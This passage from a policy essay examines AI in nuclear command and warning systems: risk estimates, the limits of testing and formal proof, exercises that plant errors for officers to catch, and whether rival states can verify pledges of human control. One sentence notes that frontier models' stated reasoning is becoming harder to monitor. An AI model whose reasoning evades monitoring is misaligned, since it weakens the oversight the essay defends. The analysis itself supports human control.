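| The conference call misses it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The president orders a launch | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Risk of a mistaken launch | 1 in 20 million a year | 1 in 400,000 a year |

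The model is equally accurate in both columns, and a human decides in both. But the second arrangement is 50 times more dangerous and far above the proposed limit, because the officers no longer have an independent view. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that only requires a human decision.

Plant operators can estimate how often a pump or valve fails because they have seen many of them fail. Even nuclear power regulators lack a comparable method for AI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes a report on AI in the nuclear industry: "Currently no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". *Past Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025), from the Vienna research center VCDNP, likewise describes an urgent need for ways to assure that AI systems work properly.

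Human errors are also hard to quantify. The West Point experiment gave only a rough estimate of how often cadets followed wrong advice, even on the simple task of identifying aircraft. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their methods account poorly for people, organizations and safety culture. They note that the NRC has kept some fixed requirements and still insists on several layers of protection.

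The limit would also cover only the "never" half of the always/never requirement. A warning system that dismissed every alarm would pass, so a government would need a second limit for missed attacks. Testing against Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, requires a reliable estimate of the risk without AI, which nobody has. States would also have to agree on a method. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) reports that 50 specialists at a 2019 workshop found they had no common standards for the performance of NC3.

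Saltini and Pan accept that calculating the risk may prove impossible, but think trying would be worthwhile because it would expose how little a promise of human control guarantees. They are partly right, but a failure to calculate the risk would not show that a human decision is useless, so replacing that requirement with a number would be a mistake. The event tree is more useful for comparing two designs than for proving that either is safe. Anyone who proposed the merged display would have to state how often officers would miss an error and defend the figure.

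### What a clean test record proves

Testers can estimate a system's failure rate by running it many times and counting its failures, but this works badly when failures are rare. Suppose a program has the same chance *p* of failing in each independent trial. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes all *n*, the upper 95 percent bound on its failure rate is the highest value of *p* that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time, which is about 3/*n*.

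| Record without a failure | Upper 95 percent bound |
|---|---|
| 60 exercises | 1 in 20 per exercise |
| 66 years of missile warning, 1960 to 2026 | About 1 in 22 a year |
| 3,000 harmless signals | 1 in 1,000 per signal |
| 30 million years of operation | 1 in 10 million a year |

The second row is based on the danger being the same every year, which is certainly wrong, but it shows how little the absence of a mistaken launch since 1960 can prove. The real risk may be far lower than one in 22, but the record is too short to establish that, so analysts need to know how the system works.

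Developers can run millions of simulated alarms, but the results apply only to the kinds of alarm they simulate. Soviet engineers would have missed the satellite fault behind the false alarm of September 1983, even after testing a billion simulated nights, unless they had included the alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that triggered it.

Developers have no data from an actual nuclear attack on which to test an AI component. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that a system trained on other crises may miss or misread signals in a nuclear one, and that peacetime data differ from crisis data. Before a war, an enemy might move its submarines, jam radars or test missiles more often. Even a model that had performed perfectly in peacetime would first receive such data in a crisis, when an error could do the most harm.

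Some components are much easier to test than others. Agahi, for example, describes software that would look for odd readings from faulty sensors, which engineers can test by disconnecting or damaging a sensor. Software that dismisses harmless heat sources can also learn from real cases. If puzzling signals arrived as often as they did for American officers in 1979 and 1980, a new filter running silently beside the old system would process 3,000 of them in about 15 months. If it raised no false alarm in that time, its peacetime false-alarm rate would probably be below one in 1,000, but the trial would provide almost no evidence about whether it would recognize a real attack.

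Good test results from one version of a model may also be weak evidence about the next, because retraining the model to fix one mistake can change its answers elsewhere. A government could freeze one version and test it for years, but it would then be using an old model while its rivals adopted new ones.

### What engineers can prove

Engineers don't need to count failures if they can prove a program will never fail in a particular way. They write a precise specification, and a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that the program meets it. This can be extremely slow; verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

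A proof covers only the properties in the specification. For example, engineers might prove that a program never makes a certain kind of memory error, but the program could still have other faults.

A learned model's judgment has no such specification. A person understands "Report an attack only when there is one", but nobody can translate it into exact conditions on satellite and radar readings. Developers use learned models largely because they can't write such conditions. The Air Force's search for unintended functions faces the same difficulty, since a language model can respond to almost any request and its developers have no complete list of what it can do. Reading a model's stated reasoning is not a dependable substitute for these checks, because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

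Engineers can still prove things about the ordinary software around the model. They could show that the model cannot send a launch order, that the display always includes each sensor's own data, or that no alert level can rise on the model's output alone. These proofs would hold however badly the model behaved, provided the specification was right and the equipment worked as assumed.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants in an international nuclear power project discussed checking an AI system's output against fixed rules or physics-based models. In missile warning, a separate program could reject any track that no missile could physically fly. It would not catch false tracks that are physically plausible, such as those in the realistic attack simulation of November 1979.

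### Testing people and software together

Certifying the software and separately training the officers who operate it would not show how they perform together. Saltini and Pan's event tree includes the chance that operators check the original sensor data, which can be estimated only by watching them work with the software.

The West Point researchers deliberately gave some cadets wrong advice. A warning center could adapt this method in exercises, using software that sometimes reports an attack that the sensor data doesn't show and sometimes hides a simulated missile. The organizers would count the errors that officers caught and the correct warnings that they rejected. They would need equipment separate from the live warning system, because an attack simulation reached NORAD's live screens in 1979.

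Even a large program of exercises would produce only modest evidence. If officers faced one planted error a week and caught every one, it would take almost six years to show that they probably missed fewer than one in 100. They would also know that errors were common in exercises, so they might be more alert than during a quiet year with reliable software. But the exercises could still be valuable, since they would give officers regular reasons to look at the sensor data and disagree with the machine.

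The president is harder to include in these tests. Every president since Richard Nixon except Jimmy Carter had refused invitations to take part in strategic nuclear exercises, according to The Cipher Brief's account of a disclosure made public around 2021. That year, Defense Daily reported a House proposal to require the president to join at least one large-scale nuclear command exercise, which the House Armed Services Committee wanted held in the first year of each term. Congress changed the provision before passing the defense act. If presidents don't take part, analysts can measure how warning officers respond to bad advice but still have to guess how the person with sole authority to order a launch would respond.

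## Whether rival states could verify each other's human control

The Pentagon would struggle to measure how well its officers catch an AI system's mistakes, even though it can inspect its own software and plant errors in its own exercises. Rival governments can't run these checks on each other, so if China promised that humans would control its nuclear weapons, American officials would have to judge the promise without them. China would have the same difficulty with an American promise.

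### Why missiles are easier to check than software

Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads while covers hid the warheads' design. Between visits, each side used satellites to monitor the other's silos, which take so long to build that neither could have added many unseen. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

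Inspectors have much less to look at with AI. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in his reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The same AI software can run on civilian and military networks, and a satellite or drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. Kahl adds that proving compliance might require so much openness that it would expose weak points or help spies, so one or both sides might refuse. This objection is strongest for nuclear command, where a state would have to show a rival how warnings reach its leader.

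Software also changes quickly, so inspectors could approve a warning program one day and know nothing about the version installed the next. Cryptographic hash functions could help a little. A hash function turns a program into a short string of characters, and in practice any change to the program produces a different string. A state could give its rival the string while keeping the program secret, and inspectors could later confirm that the program had not changed. But they would not know what the program did or whether the warning center used it.

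Even a complete copy of the code would not show how the officers using the system would behave. An inspector in a warning center could see that officers had a separate line to the radars, but not whether they would still check it after three years without an alarm.

### Demonstrations

Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same exchange, writes that a state's human control "must be demonstrable", not just declared, because in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval. A state could try to demonstrate its control by inviting foreign observers to an exercise in which officers receive a false warning and reject it.

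The observers would learn that one crew, probably a well-chosen one, could do this once. They would learn little about whether the state was keeping its promise, because a state breaking it could stage the same exercise. As an invented example, suppose that before any check, a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the promise is being kept.

| Check | Chance that an honest state passes | Chance that a cheating state passes | Chance that a state which passes is honest |
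|---|---|---|---|
| Counting missiles | 95% | 10% | About 90% |
| Watching a staged exercise | 95% | 90% | About 51% |

The exercise is almost worthless as verification, though the visitors might take home some good ideas.

### Reviews and testing methods

Nuclear-armed states could also carry out fail-safe reviews in parallel. Each would examine its own forces, then tell the others that it had finished and perhaps which kinds of weakness it had found. Su and colleagues want these reviews to cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. They also suggest that states that already cooperate on strategic matters could develop a common way to assess AI risks.

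A reciprocal review would show only that each government had assigned people to do it, not how thorough they were or what the government did afterwards. The American review that ended in 2024 is discouraging because even the American public has not seen its findings. Still, a government that has looked for its own weaknesses is probably safer than one that hasn't, even if its rivals never see the results.

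Kahl's easier proposal is to exchange principles for testing military AI and to document the processes, "not code". The exchange would cover AI in surveillance, command and control, and weapons. Chinese engineers could then ask how the Pentagon measures whether officers catch planted errors, and they would learn something even from a vague answer. But they could not confirm that the Pentagon ran the tests it described.

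Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, gives some reason for optimism in a November 2026 paper. Much military AI has commercial origins, so some of its standards and testing practices are already public, and an agreement could refer to those without involving classified programs. This argument is stronger for a language model that summarizes intelligence than for a missile-warning filter, which has no close commercial equivalent.

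### The precedent of the coded locks

Su and colleagues compare such cooperation to past work among nuclear-armed states on permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. They date the locks to the 1980s, but the locks appeared about two decades earlier. Their history is also more mixed than the comparison suggests.

The Kennedy administration publicly described the coded locks on American nuclear weapons in December 1962, reportedly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. It risked little by doing so, because a rival can use the idea of a coded lock without learning how to build the American one.

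The New York Times reported in 2007 that American scientists began secret talks with French ones in the early 1970s about improving French warheads. To stay within the law, the Americans used "negative guidance", or "20 questions", in which the French described their plans and the Americans indicated whether those plans were on the right track. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia declassified some warhead information so that they could share safety and security methods.

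China asked about the locks in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused. According to the Times, the administration feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered giving the locks to Pakistan but decided that legal restrictions prevented it. It instead gave Pakistan almost $100 million worth of other help with nuclear security. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden "kill switch".

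So the United States helped an ally and a weakened former enemy, and turned down the country that matters most to the current debate. The same suspicions would apply to AI. No government would install a rival's software in its warning system or give a rival a model whose faults that rival could study.

States can share safety methods more easily than devices. "Always show officers the direct sensor data" is useful advice to any nuclear-armed state, and sharing it reveals nothing about American satellites. Negative guidance might also work. One side's engineers would describe a planned test, and the other side's would say whether it would have caught a failure they knew about. But when Americans shared safety methods with the French, they were trying to make French weapons safer, not to check whether France used the methods. This kind of cooperation can reduce the risk of an accident, but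 it doesn't verify what the other state does.

### Notifications and limits on behavior

Governments can check some promises without seeing software, because those promises concern military activity that other states can observe. Kahl suggests that the United States and China notify each other of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms, and afterwards share what they learned about safety. Sun also suggests that states give advance notice when they deploy such systems.

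In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) propose building US-Chinese arms control around this kind of conduct. Su and colleagues take the same approach and cite two Cold War agreements as models, one from 1972 on preventing incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. They would apply it to activities that might threaten a rival's nuclear forces, such as using AI to track submarines. In December 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States announced a test of algorithms that process sonar data to follow Chinese submarines.

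Behavioral rules work only for the part of the behavior that the other side can see. A captain can tell when another ship has come too close, but not whether an algorithm helped it find him. These rules also don't cover what happens inside a warning center. They help with nuclear decisions only indirectly, since fewer alarming encounters would mean fewer occasions to misread a warning.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but each side would judge for itself what was necessary. Rival states could easily write a similar clause on AI, but it would be as hard to enforce as the 1971 promise.

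Notification can also fail inside the government that receives it, as apparently happened in Russia before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995.

Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they consider achievable soon because no such system is thought to be in operation. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional. A ban that broad would appeal much less to militaries, which want autonomous conventional drones. Inspectors would face Kahl's problem too, since they couldn't tell an autonomous aircraft from an ordinary one by looking at it.

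Several of the proposals concern attacks on the other side's command system. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published theirs in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang would forbid AI to attack such systems autonomously. Kahl goes further and wants both countries to promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command.

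Kahl's version of the rule would be easier to check than Sisson's. Under Sisson's, a country that found an intruder in its command network would need to know whether a human had approved the attack, and it could not tell. Under Kahl's, it would only need to show that the other side was responsible and had used AI, though both would be hard to show during a crisis.

### Published doctrine and definitions

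States reveal the least when they only publish their policies. Su and colleagues recommend national declarations on how each state is integrating AI, which the UN Security Council could endorse. Outsiders could then compare declarations between countries and over time. Analysts could spot the change in the American pledge in May 2026 only because the earlier version was public.

But two governments can use the same words for different practices. Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the term to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Experience suggests that agreeing on one would take a long time. Sisson and Jiang both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), the participants found early on that the lack of common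 definitions kept them from understanding each other. They began a glossary with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", and compared the two sides' definitions rather than trying to agree on a single one.

Putting the two definitions side by side was probably wise, because it at least shows where the disagreement lies, which a compromise definition might have hidden. Neither approach would reveal whether a warning officer in either country has the time and information to disagree with his software's output.

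### Crisis lines

A crisis line does not require a state to disclose anything in advance. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Su and colleagues cite the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 and a 2013 link for cyber incidents as models, and think a similar line could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. Deepfakes and other AI-generated disinformation spread during the two countries' armed conflict in May 2025.

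Because AI can now imitate a leader's voice, the line needs protection. Kahl wants both governments to promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications, and to agree on ways to verify text and voice messages. Like the president's codes, these procedures would establish who was speaking, but not whether he was telling the truth. Keeping AI off the line altogether would also mean using human translators. Human translation is slower, but it avoids the risk that software changes a threat into a warning, or the reverse.

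A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A hotline answered that slowly would not help with a missile warning. It might have helped with the false intelligence about the Chinese ship in 2026, when American forces were still planning to intercept it.

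### The diplomatic record to December 2026

On 6 November 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia both voted against it. The same day, the committee approved a broader resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Many governments that were willing to discuss military AI in general evidently had doubts about the nuclear text.

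The United States voted against the broader resolution, though it had supported a similar text in 2024. It said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. This explanation probably applies to the nuclear resolution as well, but the American delegation did not give it for that vote. Japan abstained on the nuclear resolution, saying that it had considered the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

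On 1 December 2025, the full UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. In it, members demand "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which covers far more than the decision to launch. They urge nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" this control, and to inform relevant forums voluntarily about how they carry it out, "without prejudice to national security", which lets each state decide what to withhold. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, even when they use the word "demands". Members put the subject on the agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

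The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus on a final document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. The American and Russian reports to the conference therefore remain statements of national policy, and the conference produced no agreed text on AI. An agreement would not have covered India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined the treaty.

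American and Chinese leaders have made more progress, though slowly. The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear use. When Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and held no follow-up talks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

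The United States and China met again in Washington that September. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. China's said that "AI must be kept under human control". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan points out that none of this comes with verification or enforcement, and prefers to judge it as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may prevent an accidental escalation.

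Neither the Chinese nor the US government has publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals. The two would also find negotiations awkward, because China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department while the United States divides the subject among several agencies. A worldwide treaty is further off. The South China Morning Post reported that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate but saw broad agreement on keeping the use of force under human control.

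### What an unverifiable pledge is worth

Skeptics have a strong historical example in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. A promise about software inside a command bunker would be even easier to break. Such a promise could also do harm if a government relaxed because it believed a rival, or claimed credit for a promise that changed nothing. Saltini and Pan demand measurable limits on risk because of this kind of doubt. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

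The other view is that a pledge mainly restrains the government that makes it. Tsinghua CISS describes the understanding between Biden and Xi as a "clear red line". A Chinese or American officer can cite that understanding when opposing a risky project, and a contractor who reads it may not propose such a project. In the United States, Congress took up the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop, and generals repeat it when they explain their plans for AI.

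Timing also supports this view. Perry World House argues that militaries adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, so an agreement reached now would apply while armed forces were still deciding how to use the technology. Requiring separate sensor displays in a contract is cheaper than rebuilding a warning center that lacks them.

There is still little evidence that pledges change behavior. Nobody has publicly identified a nuclear AI project that a government canceled or redesigned because of a pledge. American commanders also had their own reasons to keep humans in charge of launches, and might have written the same policy without Biden's meeting with Xi.

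The lack of verification matters more for some promises than for others. A government has little to gain from secretly letting a machine launch its weapons, because it would risk an accidental war and a secret system wouldn't frighten anyone into backing down. A promise to keep the launch decision in human hands may therefore hold fairly well without inspectors, although Perimeter shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders may build something close to an automatic launch system anyway. A promise to give warning officers independent information is more fragile, because a government could save money and staff by breaking it. Rivals would be unlikely to notice, and the government itself might not consider a merged display or a smaller night shift a breach.
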